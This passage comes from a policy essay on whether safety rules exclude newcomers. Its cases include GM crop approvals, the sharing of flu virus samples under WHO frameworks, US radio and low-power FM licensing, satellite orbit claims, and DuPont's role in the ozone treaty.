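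India had the clearest case of a safety rule creating an effective monopoly. In 2002 it approved a Bt cotton from a joint venture between Monsanto and the Indian seed company Mahyco. Graff and his colleagues searched Indian records and found no patent on the gene, so competitors could legally breed it into their own cotton. But each new variety needed its own biosafety approval. A competitor could spend millions of rupees repeating tests on a gene that regulators had already reviewed, or pay the joint venture to use its data. Nearly all of them paid, and India did not approve another company's Bt event until 2006.

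Indian cotton would have been just as safe with fewer repeated tests, because the gene was the same. The regulator could have let later applicants rely on the first company's data, perhaps for a fee it set, which would have kept the safety check and removed most of the monopoly.

It is less clear whether the large companies wanted any of this. Monsanto executives asked the White House for regulation in 1986, partly to reassure the public. Zilberman and his co-authors think large biotechnology companies are more likely than small ones to support strict procedures, because they can afford them. But CropLife Australia (2011), the industry's trade body, asked governments to revisit their requirements and complained that the costs were hurting public institutions and smaller companies. A company can dislike paying for approval and still be glad that its competitors must pay too. That does not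 meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because nobody has shown that the companies' lobbying produced the costs.

Excluded developers usually chose another crop, licensed their discovery to a large company or left the field. They rarely broke the rules. Graff's team also found small firms and public institutes turning to newer genetic methods that fell outside the American definition of a regulated plant. Farmers were more willing to break the rules. In 2001 Indian officials discovered an unapproved Bt cotton growing in Gujarat, and Brazilian farmers grew GM soybeans from smuggled Argentine seed for years before their government legalized the crop.

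### Was Europe protecting its chemical companies?

The European Union approved a few GM crops in the 1990s and then almost stopped. The usual explanation is that Europeans didn't want them, but from 2009 the economists Gregory Graff, Gal Hochman and David Zilberman argued that Europe's strict rules also protected its farm-chemical industry.

A plant that makes its own insecticide reduces the market for insecticide. Zilberman and his colleagues report that GM seed replaced about 10 percent of farm-chemical sales around 2000. Many of the companies that lost those sales were European, while most of the companies selling the seed were American. Early surveys found no significant difference between European and American consumers' attitudes to the technology, which suggests that public opinion alone doesn't explain why the rules differed. European policy also fits the view that the rules protected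 incumbents. The EU restricted the growing of GM crops, which would have replaced European chemicals, but kept importing GM feed, which its livestock farmers needed.

This is evidence of an interest, but it doesn't show that the industry acted on it. The economists say only that fear of losses "may have motivated" chemical companies to support regulation, and they list other causes. Europe had a series of food scares in the late 1990s, including mad cow disease, and many people stopped trusting official assurances. Campaigners presented Monsanto as a foreign bully. *Sustainable Development as Ecological Modernisation* describes how the European Commission, by contrast, promoted GM crops to keep Europe competitive and met public protest as a result.

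Later events also count against protection as the main cause. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States because of resistance in Europe. In 2018 Bayer, also German, bought Monsanto, which gave a European company the largest GM seed business in the world. Europe's rules on growing GM crops still remained strict. Protection may have helped to start the policy, but public opinion better explains why it lasted.

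The United States, Canada and Argentina took the matter to the World Trade Organization. *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* (Skogstad, 2011) treats the American complaint as the point when the differences between the two approaches became fully apparent. In 2006 the WTO's panel found that the EU had in effect suspended approvals from June 1999 to August 2003, causing undue delay. It also found that six member states had banned approved GM products without an adequate risk assessment.

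The ruling was narrower than either side's supporters suggested. The panel left the EU free to require approval before sale. It didn't decide whether GM food was safe, and it didn't find that the EU had delayed the products to shelter its own industry. The EU had cited the Cartagena Protocol in its defence, but the panel declined to apply a treaty that the complaining countries hadn't joined.

### Argentina changes the entry requirement

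In 2015, Argentina wrote a lighter rule instead of suing over a strict one, becoming the first country with a procedure for plants from newer breeding methods, chiefly gene editing. Gene editing can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species.

In Argentina, a developer asks the government's biosafety committee whether its product counts as genetically modified. The test depends on whether the finished plant contains a "new combination" of genetic material, a definition from the Cartagena Protocol, although Argentina isn't a party to it. *Advancements in genomic crop techniques and considerations for regulation and food safety* explains that a small mutation doesn't normally qualify. A plant that doesn't count as genetically modified goes through the ordinary registration for new varieties and avoids years of GM review. *Global regulatory trends of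 genome editing technology in agriculture and food* notes that the committee can still alert other departments if the plant has unusual characteristics. A developer can also ask before the work is finished, which helps a small company estimate its costs and find investors.

*Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics* (Whelan, Gutti and Lema, 2020) compared everyone who had won approval for a GM product in Argentina since 1996 with everyone who had received a "not GM" answer under the new procedure.

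| | GM approvals, 23 years | "Not GM" answers, about 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Who obtained them | Only multinationals for the first two decades, a few others since | Public institutes and small Argentine firms for about half, small foreign firms for most of the rest |
| Largest single share | 40 percent, one multinational | 23 percent, one Argentine public institute |
| What they covered | Mostly soybeans, maize and cotton | A wider range of crops, plus animals and microbes |

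More organisations had used the new procedure in three years than had got a GM product approved in 23 years. This is the most direct evidence from the crop case that a rule's design affects who enters.

The numbers are small, and the authors call their findings preliminary. Many of the answers concerned unfinished projects, and even a finished product may never reach a farmer. Gene editing is also cheaper and easier than the older methods, so small developers might have come forward under any rule. The paper came partly from the Argentine government's biotechnology directorate, which had a stake in the procedure's success. A more recent paper by Goberna, Whelan and colleagues (2022), in *Genomic Editing*, also reports more opportunity for local developers, but it too came partly from the directorate.

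American experience suggests that the rule itself kept some developers out. In 2010 the US Department of Agriculture began letting developers ask whether their plant fell under its GM rules. Over the next ten years nearly four times as many organisations used this route as went through the full petition, and they brought more than five times as many kinds of crop. Some of their plants were made with older genetic engineering, so the convenience of gene editing can't account for all of these developers.

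A lighter rule is an improvement only if it protects people equally well. Argentina's regulators reasoned that a plant with no added gene carries much the same risks as one from ordinary breeding, which seems right for small edits. They didn't lower the requirements for plants with foreign genes, so a public laboratory that wants to put a vaccine into a banana, for example, must still go through the expensive approval process.

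### Why Indonesia stopped sending viruses

Flu viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. According to *Navigating the policy landscape*, the World Health Organization (WHO) has coordinated a network of laboratories for this purpose since 1952. National laboratories send in viruses from their patients, and a few leading laboratories study them and pass suitable strains to vaccine companies. For half a century, countries shared samples without any contract or treaty requiring it.

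By the end of 2006, H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than anywhere else. The virus didn't spread easily between humans, but scientists feared that it might start to, and they needed Indonesia's samples to detect the change. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) reports that an Australian company developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given to the WHO. The WHO also acknowledged that people had sought patents on modified versions of shared samples without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia then stopped sending samples.

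It complained that poor countries supplied viruses for free, companies in rich countries turned them into products, and the poor countries then couldn't afford the products. This was a fair description. Experts had already warned that developing countries would get little vaccine in a pandemic, because a few factories in richer countries made most of it. The network supplied those factories with free raw material and placed no obligations on them in return, though nobody had designed it to favour them.

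Indonesia's legal argument was weaker than its moral one. Indonesia claimed ownership of the viruses under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the parent treaty of the Cartagena Protocol, which recognises each country's rights over its biological resources. Fidler objects that the convention was meant to stop foreign companies from profiting from plants and knowledge that local people had looked after. Indonesia hadn't cultivated H5N1 and was trying to wipe it out.

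The United States argued that the WHO's revised health regulations required countries to share virus samples, but this argument also had gaps. The regulations came into force only in June 2007, after the dispute had begun. They required countries to provide "public health information", and lawyers disagreed about whether that included virus samples.

In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to give $18 million to six developing countries, including Indonesia, to help them make vaccines, but the stand-off continued. In May the WHO's members asked its director-general to work out fairer terms and create an international vaccine stockpile. Indonesia resumed some sharing in September, but the underlying disagreement remained, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*.

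*Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests* notes that the Indonesian health minister's campaign was also partly for voters at home, who liked to see a minister stand up to powerful foreigners. Western governments worried about giving in to "viral blackmail". Their worry was reasonable, since a delay in detecting a pandemic strain could have cost lives everywhere, including in Indonesia.

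### What the 2011 framework offered

The negotiations took four years. In 2009, midway through, a different flu virus caused a pandemic, and rich countries reserved most of the early vaccine. The WHO eventually sent donated doses to 77 countries, but many arrived after the worst had passed, which made Indonesia's prediction look accurate.

In May 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which treats sharing viruses and sharing the resulting benefits as equally important. It works mainly through contracts.

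- Laboratories in the network share viruses with each other under standard terms, which say that neither side should seek patents on the material.
- A vaccine company that wants a virus must first sign an agreement with the WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list. It can promise to donate about 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, or to reserve about 10 percent for the WHO at an affordable price. It can also license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.
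- Companies that use the network together pay half of its running costs each year, which came to about $28 million when the framework began.

Indonesia did resume sharing samples, and the WHO's list of strains for possible H5N1 vaccines includes one it collected in 2011. The framework was only part of the reason, since Indonesia had replaced its health minister in 2009 and had shared some samples before the new terms existed. Its human cases of H5N1 also fell to a handful a year, so it had far fewer samples to withhold.

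The new terms didn't end the withholding of samples elsewhere. In 2018 American officials complained that China had withheld samples of another dangerous bird flu, H7N9, for more than a year. China was a large vaccine producer, so fairer terms for poor countries gave it no particular reason to share samples.

The framework has two other gaps. Its promise of vaccine takes effect only in a flu pandemic, and there hasn't been one since 2011, so nobody knows whether companies and their governments would let the doses leave the country. It also covers only physical samples, but vaccine makers can now start from a downloaded copy of the virus's genetic sequence.

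### The missing annex

Countries had no such bargain for diseases other than influenza. In Brazil in 2016, laws on sharing biological material held up foreign access to Zika virus samples, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*. During the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries again bought most of the early vaccine.

On May 20, 2025, the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO calls the first of its kind and legally binding. It extends the influenza bargain to other diseases and increases what participating manufacturers must contribute. They are to make 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. But negotiators left the details to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit sharing", and countries can't sign the agreement until they adopt the annex.

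The members missed their first deadline, in May 2026. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), sent from Geneva and Brasília, asked heads of government to finish the work. The members met again in July and agreed only that they needed more talks.

*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by the Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' demands, describes the September round. Delegates were still discussing which germs count as having "pandemic potential", what a country must do when it finds one, and which laboratories and sequence databases belong in the system. They also hadn't settled whether to exclude influenza, which already has its own framework. Delegates from rich and poor countries told the network that the mood was calm, and some saw no reason to hurry.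 In November, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, was joining the leadership of the talks. The current aim is to present the annex in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

The United States left the WHO in January 2026. Several of the largest vaccine makers are American, and their government won't be a party to any agreement the remaining members reach. A virus that a Congolese laboratory shares under the new system could therefore help an American company make a vaccine that its government has no duty to let it export.

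### Why one group could bargain

Few people outside economics said that the rules for modified crops protected incumbents, although the rules largely had that effect because they favoured big seed companies. Most of Monsanto's critics wanted stricter rules, which would have raised the cost of competing with it. In the virus case, the charge was about who benefited from a safety system, and it was easy to understand. Other developing countries took Indonesia's side, even some of its neighbours that were just as exposed to bird flu.

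Indonesia also had virus samples that the insiders needed and couldn't get elsewhere. A university with a disease-resistant cassava has nothing to withhold from a regulator or from Monsanto, and if it drops the project, no international body raises an alarm. The crops are still lost, but nobody can identify the farmers who would have grown them. A government can therefore ignore exclusion by cost much more easily than an open refusal, even if the exclusion does as much harm.

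The two remedies reflect this difference. Argentina judged that full tests added little safety for small edits, so it reduced the testing it required, which it could do alone. The WHO's members still expected countries to share samples but attached benefits to sharing, which took four years of talks and needed the companies' agreement. Neither remedy has been fully tested. Nobody has compared gene-edited crops from the same developers under a strict rule and a light one, and no vaccine maker has yet had to hand over its 10 percent in a pandemic.

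Withholding virus samples is also a weak long-term strategy, because the virus can spread beyond the country that withholds them. Brazil's control over Zika samples lasted until the disease reached Puerto Rico, a US territory, where the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could collect its own.

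## Radio spectrum: interference rules and who was kept out

Universities that drop a modified crop have usually run out of money for the tests, but a radio regulator has to turn people away however much money they have, because a frequency can carry only so many stations in one place. When two nearby stations use the same frequency, a receiver picks up both and the listener hears a jumble. This interference spoils a concert broadcast, and on a ship or an aircraft it can drown out a distress call.

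Interference is also easier to measure than most dangers. Engineers can switch on a transmitter, drive a receiver around it and note where reception fails. Other people can therefore check an established broadcaster's claim that a newcomer would cause interference, as they eventually did in the United States.

### The Radio Act of 1927

Congress first required radio licences in 1912, four months after the Titanic sank, when radio was used mostly for telegraph messages to and from ships. Regular broadcasting began in 1920. Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce, kept the stations apart by assigning them frequencies and refusing latecomers. In April 1926 a federal court ruled that he had no power to do this. In the second half of that year about 75 new stations went on the air, and a similar number of old ones changed frequency. Early in 1927 Congress passed the Radio Act, which set up a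 commission to license stations according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) replaced it in 1934.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that scarcity did not require the government to assign radio frequencies. Land is scarce too, since nobody can grow wheat and park cars on the same plot, and the law deals with that by letting people own and sell it. Coase thought Congress could have done the same with frequencies. As Essential Scholars (2023) summarises his argument, policy should aim for the most valuable use of the spectrum, not the least interference. A regulator who only wants less interference will nearly always have a reason to refuse newcomers.

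Coase blamed muddled thinking for the way radio was regulated, but another economist, Hazlett (1990), argued in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* that everyone involved knew what they were doing and that the rules protected incumbents. In November 1926 an Illinois court had already solved the interference problem the way Coase later proposed, by recognizing a station's right to its frequency. A Chicago station had moved close to the frequency of WGN, which belonged to the Chicago Tribune, and the judge told it to keep 50 kilocycles away because WGN had got there first and built up an audience. Congress responded within weeks by requiring broadcasters to sign away any claim to own a frequency.

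Hazlett sees a bargain in which politicians gained influence over broadcasters and protected them from competitors in return. In 1925 the National Association of Broadcasters had asked for licences based on the needs of the public, with "due consideration" for existing stations. In April 1927 the new commission declined to widen the broadcast band, although other frequencies were available and a wider band would have eased the crowding. Its official reason was that listeners would have had the inconvenience of needing new sets to hear the extra stations, but their old sets would still have received the existing ones. Under the commission, the number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933.

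In *Radio Regulation Revisited*, Moss and Fein (2003) defend Congress against the charge that it colluded with commercial broadcasters. From the hearings and debates, they found that lawmakers worried less about interference than about a few companies controlling what Americans heard. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas warned that someone could start another newspaper if a trust bought every existing one, but if it bought the radio stations, "the public will be helpless to establish others". Congress also barred foreigners from holding licences, which reduced the number of possible buyers for a station and which station owners had little obvious reason to want. Moss and Fein accept that the commission favoured commercial broadcasters, but think it "too great a leap" to conclude from this that Congress had colluded with them.

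Hazlett has the better evidence about what the commission did, because its refusal to widen the band is hard to explain as an attempt to reduce interference. His evidence about what legislators wanted is weaker, though their speeches against monopoly aren't conclusive either.

The alternative, a national rule giving each frequency to its first user, would also have protected incumbents. The Illinois court sided with WGN on that principle, and applying it nationally would have given the established stations their frequencies permanently and free of charge. A newcomer could still have claimed an unused frequency or bought a station. But when the Commerce Department refused the Chicago Federation of Labor a free licence in 1926, buying a station would have cost it about $250,000.

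Reason (2024), a libertarian magazine, repeated the charge, calling the commission a "cartelization device" and blaming it for holding back FM radio and mobile phones for decades. The United States has auctioned many licences since 1994, much as Coase advised, but auctions don't help a church or neighbourhood group that wants to run a small station and can't afford to bid.

### A hundred watts

In January 2000 the FCC created low-power FM, a radio service open only to non-profit organisations, which couldn't sell advertising. A station could use at most 100 watts. According to the FCC's *Economic Impact of Low-Power FM Stations on Commercial FM Radio* (2012), its signal would reach about 3.5 miles (5.6 kilometres), while the median commercial FM station reaches 26 miles. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP) reports that more than 3,000 organisations applied.

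The dispute was about how close on the dial a small station could be to a big one. American FM channels are 0.2 megahertz apart. If a big station broadcasts on 100.1, its "third-adjacent" neighbours are three steps away, on 99.5 and 100.7. The FCC made low-power stations keep a minimum geographic distance from any station on the same channel or within two steps of it. Its studies suggested that this requirement was unnecessary for stations three steps away, and in September 2000 it added a procedure for dealing with complaints in case the studies were wrong.

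Protecting the third channel on each side of a big station's own means the station blocks seven channels for miles around instead of five. In a city with dozens of stations, that can block every channel on the dial.

The NAB objected, and so did National Public Radio (NPR), whose member stations are themselves non-profit. REC Networks, which campaigns for low-power radio, says the NAB gave every member of Congress a compact disc of simulated interference. In December 2000 Congress added the third step to a spending bill for the District of Columbia and ordered an independent test of whether it was needed. RCFP reports that, by the FCC's account, the added step eliminated close to 80 percent of the applicants. It also closed nearly every major city to small stations. The broadcasters had not captured the FCC in this case, but had gone to Congress to override it.

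### What MITRE measured

MITRE, a non-profit research company, ran the test. Its contractor broadcast from temporary low-power stations in seven communities and took more than 1,400 measurements. MITRE delivered the results in June 2003, and the FCC summarised them in its *Report to the Congress on the Low Power FM Interference Testing Program* (2004).

| Finding | Distance from the low-power transmitter |
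|---|---|
| No 100-watt station significantly harmed reception of a big station beyond | 126 metres |
| No significant harm in any test, except one odd result, beyond | 333 metres |
| Worst case that MITRE thought possible | 1.1 kilometres |
| Reach of the low-power station's own signal | 5.6 kilometres |

A circle with a radius of 333 metres covers about a third of a square kilometre. The low-power station would serve nearly 100 square kilometres, so many more people would gain a local station than might lose a distant one's signal. Even in the worst case, the affected area is less than 4 percent of the area served.

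The FCC advised Congress to drop the third step. It also thought a second phase of testing, with listener panels, would waste another $800,000.

The NAB called the MITRE study "deeply flawed". Radio World's *NAB to FCC* reports its complaints about the choice of sites, frequencies and receivers, and its claim that MITRE's own data showed harmful interference to listeners the rules were supposed to protect. The NAB was right that there would be interference, and cheap radios did much worse than car radios, but the broadcasters greatly overstated how much there would be. Radio World's *Uncommon Knowledge*, written by a sceptic who thought the study proved nothing, noted that the trouble occurred when the receiver was very near the transmitter, and gave 50 feet as an example.

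Not all incumbents kept up their opposition, and by October 2003 NPR supported a trial of third-adjacent stations, with safeguards (NPR, 2003). By then, the accusation that the interference rules protected incumbents had become common among supporters of low-power radio. Radio World's *More LPFMs May Be Allowed* quotes the complaint that incumbents had "cried wolf".

### Before and after 2011

Congress took almost seven more years to act on the FCC's advice. The U.S. Congress' *Local Community Radio Act of 2010* (2011), which President Obama signed on January 4, 2011, removed the limit on channels three steps away. The limits on closer channels stayed, but the FCC could waive the one on channels two steps away for a station that showed it would cause no interference. A station with a waiver must go off the air as soon as the FCC tells it that it is interfering with a big station. New stations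 three steps away had to broadcast announcements for a year asking listeners to report interference. Congress also kept the extra protection for services that read newspapers aloud to blind people, which travel alongside ordinary FM signals and need special receivers.

Most of this resembles the complaint procedure that the FCC had adopted in September 2000, so a less exclusive rule already existed when Congress chose the stricter one.

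| Date | Low-power FM stations |
|---|---|
| September 2010 | 864 |
| September 2011 | 848 |
| December 2013 | 776 |
| December 2015 | 1,433 |
| December 2018 | 2,172 |
| June 2026 | 2,013 |

These are the FCC's counts, as published by RadioInsight, by Radio World (including in *Here's How FCC Station Totals Have Changed in 10 Years*) and in the FCC's *Broadcast Station Totals as of June 30, 2026* (2026). The number stayed low until 2013 because the FCC accepted no new applications between 2001 and October 2013. Some of the growth would have happened once applications reopened, whatever the spacing rule. DIYmedia's *Long-Overdue LPFM Interference Report Complete* had said that the restriction would leave room for "a few hundred at best", but more than 800 stations opened under it. Low-power radio was mostly confined to small towns but never completely shut out.

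At the broadcasters' request, Congress also ordered a study of whether low-power stations would hurt commercial ones. The FCC compared commercial stations that had low-power neighbours with others that didn't, controlling for the kind of market, and found no measurable effect on ratings or advertising revenue. The result may not hold for big markets such as New York, because most of the low-power stations the FCC could study were in small markets, partly because Congress had kept them out of the big ones.

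Still, a wish to raise rivals' costs is a poor explanation for the broadcasters' position when the rivals can't sell advertising. The broadcasters may have sincerely worried about their signals or about setting a precedent. They worried less about crowding from their own extra transmitters. In September 2010 the country had 6,161 translators and boosters, which repeat existing stations' programmes. A translator can use up to 250 watts.

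### Broadcasting without a licence

Some people the FCC excluded went on the air anyway. The FCC had stopped licensing new 10-watt stations in 1978, which left no legal way to start a very small one. In 1987 Mbanna Kantako, a blind activist, began broadcasting from a public housing project in Springfield, Illinois. Stephen Dunifer started Free Radio Berkeley in 1993 and taught other people to build transmitters. A federal judge at first refused to shut the station down, and the FCC did not win its case until 1998. By then hundreds of unlicensed stations were on the air.

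Kantako and Dunifer were openly protesting the licensing rules, so their unlicensed broadcasting is better evidence of a grievance than most evasion is. The protest also seems to have worked, since the wave of unlicensed stations was one reason the FCC created low-power FM.

If unlicensed broadcasters objected to being excluded, many of them should have applied for licenses once they could, but Congress made this impossible to test. The FCC had planned to accept people who had stopped broadcasting when told to, but the law of 2000 barred anyone who had ever taken part in an unlicensed station. Greg Ruggiero, a New York broadcaster, challenged the ban in court and lost in 2003, and the 2011 law kept it. The ban was a very poor way to turn pirates into licensed broadcasters, although Congress had some reason not to reward people for breaking the law.

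Unlicensed stations persist, mainly around New York, Miami and Boston, and many serve Haitian and other Caribbean listeners. The FM band is so crowded in these cities that the 2011 law made room for few new stations. Some of the unlicensed stations also sell advertising, which low-power licences forbid, so their operators may prefer to stay unlicensed. In 2020 Congress raised the maximum fine for unlicensed broadcasting to $100,000 a day and $2 million in total.

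### Wi-Fi and the one-watt limit

The FCC can also control interference by setting limits on a device and letting anyone use it. In May 1985 it opened three bands to equipment that transmitted at no more than one watt and spread its signal thinly over many frequencies. Few licence holders wanted one of the bands, around 2.4 gigahertz, because microwave ovens already caused interference there. Engineers published the first Wi-Fi standard for that band in 1997, and billions of devices now use it.

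A manufacturer has to show that each model meets the technical limits, but the buyer needs no permission to use it. In exchange, users get no protection from interference, so parents can't complain to the FCC if a neighbour's router drowns out their baby monitor. Anyone whose device disturbs a licensed service must switch it off.

Unlicensed use works because a weak signal fades within a short distance, which keeps any harm small and local. It would not work for stations that reach 26 miles. Incumbents have still fought it. In 2020 the FCC opened a large band around 6 gigahertz to unlicensed devices, and AT&T, electric utilities and the NAB sued, again predicting interference. In December 2021 a federal appeals court upheld nearly all of the decision but told the FCC to respond better to one of the NAB's points.

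### A place above the equator

Governments face the same problem in space. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over one spot and a fixed dish can point at it. Two satellites on the same frequencies need to be roughly two degrees apart for a dish to receive one without interference from the other, which leaves room for about 180 around the equator.

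The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, registers who uses which orbital positions and frequencies, mostly on a first-come, first-served basis. A government files a claim for itself or for a company, and later filers must avoid interfering with it. In the 1960s and 1970s, this suited the few countries that could build and launch satellites.

On December 3, 1976, a meeting of eight equatorial countries, including Colombia, Kenya and Indonesia, issued the Bogotá Declaration. It claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above their territory as a natural resource and said that anyone who put a satellite there needed their consent. The legal case was weak, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim any part of outer space. The declaration argued that the orbit depends on the Earth's gravity and so isn't part of outer space. The countries' underlying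 complaint, that the good positions would be gone before poorer countries could afford a satellite, was stronger.

Other governments ignored the claim, and the equatorial countries went on using the ITU. Indonesia had launched its first communications satellite on an American rocket five months before the meeting. Staying in the system made sense even for a country that thought it unfair, because registration protected its satellite from interference, whereas the FCC gave an unlicensed broadcaster in Springfield no comparable protection.

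The complaint led the ITU's members to change the rules at conferences in 1985 and 1988. They reserved at least one orbital position, with its own frequencies, for every country, and kept first come, first served for the most heavily used bands. A reserved position doesn't expire, even if a country takes thirty years to use it. But the country still has to pay perhaps $200 million for a satellite and a launch, and many reserved positions have stayed empty.

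The first-come, first-served rule has occasionally helped small states as well. In the late 1980s Tonga, with about 100,000 people, filed claims for 16 orbital positions and planned to rent them out. Established operators protested that Tonga had no satellites, and it settled for about six positions.

### Launch or lose it

Tonga's filings were an early case of "paper satellites", the industry's term for claims filed to hold a place or to sell it. The problem grew when companies began planning constellations, fleets of satellites in low orbits that pass overhead in turn. A single filing can cover thousands of satellites, and until 2019 a company could keep the whole claim by launching one of them within seven years.

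Governments changed the rules at an ITU conference in Egypt in 2019. For the main broadband frequencies, an operator must still launch its first satellite within seven years. It must then have 10 percent of the fleet in orbit after nine years, half after twelve and all of it after fourteen. An operator that misses a deadline keeps a claim proportional to the number of satellites it has launched. If a company files for 3,000 satellites and has 20 in orbit after nine years, its claim shrinks to 200 satellites.

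The rule is a sensible answer to speculation and applies equally to every country, but it affects them unequally. SpaceX, which builds its own rockets, had launched more than 10,000 satellites for its Starlink service by late 2025 and is unlikely to have trouble meeting deadlines of this kind, but a country that needs fifteen years to raise the money loses its place. Low orbit has no reserved shares like those the ITU created in the 1980s, so the worry behind the Bogotá Declaration applies more strongly there. A later constellation can use the same frequencies, but it has to work around the systems that filed earlier.

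Newcomers are still filing very large claims. Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021 on behalf of a private company, and Chinese organisations filed for about 200,000 in December 2025. Under the 2019 rules, Rwanda would need more than 30,000 satellites in orbit by 2030 to keep its full claim.

Since 2000, the ITU has limited how much interference low-orbit satellites may cause to the older ones above the equator. SpaceX, the newcomer in this dispute but also the world's largest satellite operator, says the limits rest on outdated assumptions and force it to waste capacity. The incumbents that own the older satellites say looser limits would harm their customers. The FCC began reconsidering the limits in 2025. Engineers can test both claims, as MITRE did with the broadcasters' claims.

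## The ozone treaty: a ban that the largest producer came to support

DuPont, an American company and the largest producer of CFCs, resisted limits on them for about a decade, then supported a treaty that led to a worldwide ban.

Researchers at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s as gases for refrigerators. CFCs are cheap and non-toxic, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans and insulating foam and used them to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it means more skin cancer. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which cut CFC production, and they later strengthened it into a ban. When Timor-Leste joined in September 2009, every member of the United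 Nations belonged to the treaty.

### DuPont changes sides

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how the company's position on regulation changed with the evidence.

| Date | Evidence about ozone | What DuPont did |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Molina and Rowland publish their theory | Promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and lobbied for delay |
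| 1980–83 | Estimates of future ozone loss fall from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent | Helped organise opposition to new limits and stopped funding research on substitutes |
| 1985–86 | British scientists discover a "hole" over Antarctica, and others argue about its cause | Supported international limits from September 1986 |
| 1987 | Research aircraft find a chlorine compound in the hole, just after governments adopt the treaty | Supported the treaty |
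| March 1988 | An international panel reports that ozone is already thinning over the northern hemisphere | Announced within a week that it would stop making CFCs |

DuPont said that it had followed the science. One of its managers told Congress that during the week of the 1988 decision, nobody had discussed the financial effects. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had already made the important commercial choice in 1986.

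By then CFCs were a poor business. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while European governments let their companies go on selling them. American producers had too many factories and couldn't raise their prices. By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified possible substitutes, but they would cost five to ten times as much, and no customer would pay that unless a ban took CFCs off the market. The substitutes were also hard to make and needed hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so only a few large companies could compete.

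Customers could afford the change because CFCs were a tiny part of the price of the products they bought. If the CFCs in a $500 refrigerator cost $2, a substitute at ten times the price adds $18. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, said that companies in this industry make money "at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

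The profit motive doesn't explain the timing, though. DuPont fought the wider limits that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980, despite already having weak profits and candidate substitutes. Part of the reason may be that the EPA's rules would have bound only American producers, while a treaty would bind their European competitors too. DuPont's support in 1987 depended on American officials ensuring that the Europeans gained no advantage. The ozone hole also changed DuPont's choices. It frightened the public, and the company's lobbyists concluded that strict American rules were coming anyway. DuPont's own scientists had calculated in 1986 that growing production would cause significant ozone loss.

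The science probably made regulation look inevitable to DuPont, and the substitutes made it tolerable, even attractive. The company still wanted 20 to 30 years to make the change, while the EPA wanted ten.

### Who gained from the ban

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the large producers gained as a group and that small producers, especially in developing countries, lost because they couldn't make the new chemicals. They call DuPont and the environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy", much like bootleggers and Baptists.

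DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies switched to washing circuit boards with water, or stopped washing them, instead of waiting for a new DuPont chemical. Congress taxed part of the extra profit that producers would have made as CFCs became scarce. It also limited HCFCs, a family of substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do. The tax is a useful precedent because it reduced the incumbents' gain without weakening the ban.

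The ozone treaty isn't regulatory capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the industry didn't pull the policy away from the public interest. DuPont's lobbying for delay between 1975 and 1986 comes closer to what they call corrosive capture. Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a hostile account, criticizes the company for denying the science and for stopping its research on substitutes once President Reagan took office.

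European chemical companies suspected that DuPont had changed sides because it had secretly made a breakthrough with substitutes. The charge that the treaty itself favoured rich countries and their companies came mostly from developing countries.

### What India and China wanted

India and China refused to join the treaty in 1987. Both had invested in making CFCs during the 1980s, and by 1989 China had twelve factories and India four. Pfluger (2010) describes their objections in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*.

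Both governments argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay to fix it. Industrialised countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 percent of its CFCs. At a 1989 conference in London, China proposed a fund financed entirely by rich countries and asked them to supply the substitutes for free.

India worried more about dependence. Its companies could make CFCs but would have to buy the substitutes from foreign manufacturers, so India wanted the technology to make them. The manufacturers didn't want to give up their patents. About two-thirds of the Indian businesses that used CFCs were small or informal, and the government didn't know how to find them all. Some Indian critics called the treaty "green imperialism" and said it shifted the blame from companies such as DuPont to millions of poor users.

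India and China could bargain because the treaty would fail without them. Under the 1987 terms, CFC consumption in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could have grown by as much as the whole world had produced in 1986. Indonesia later had the same kind of leverage with its flu viruses.

### The changes made in London

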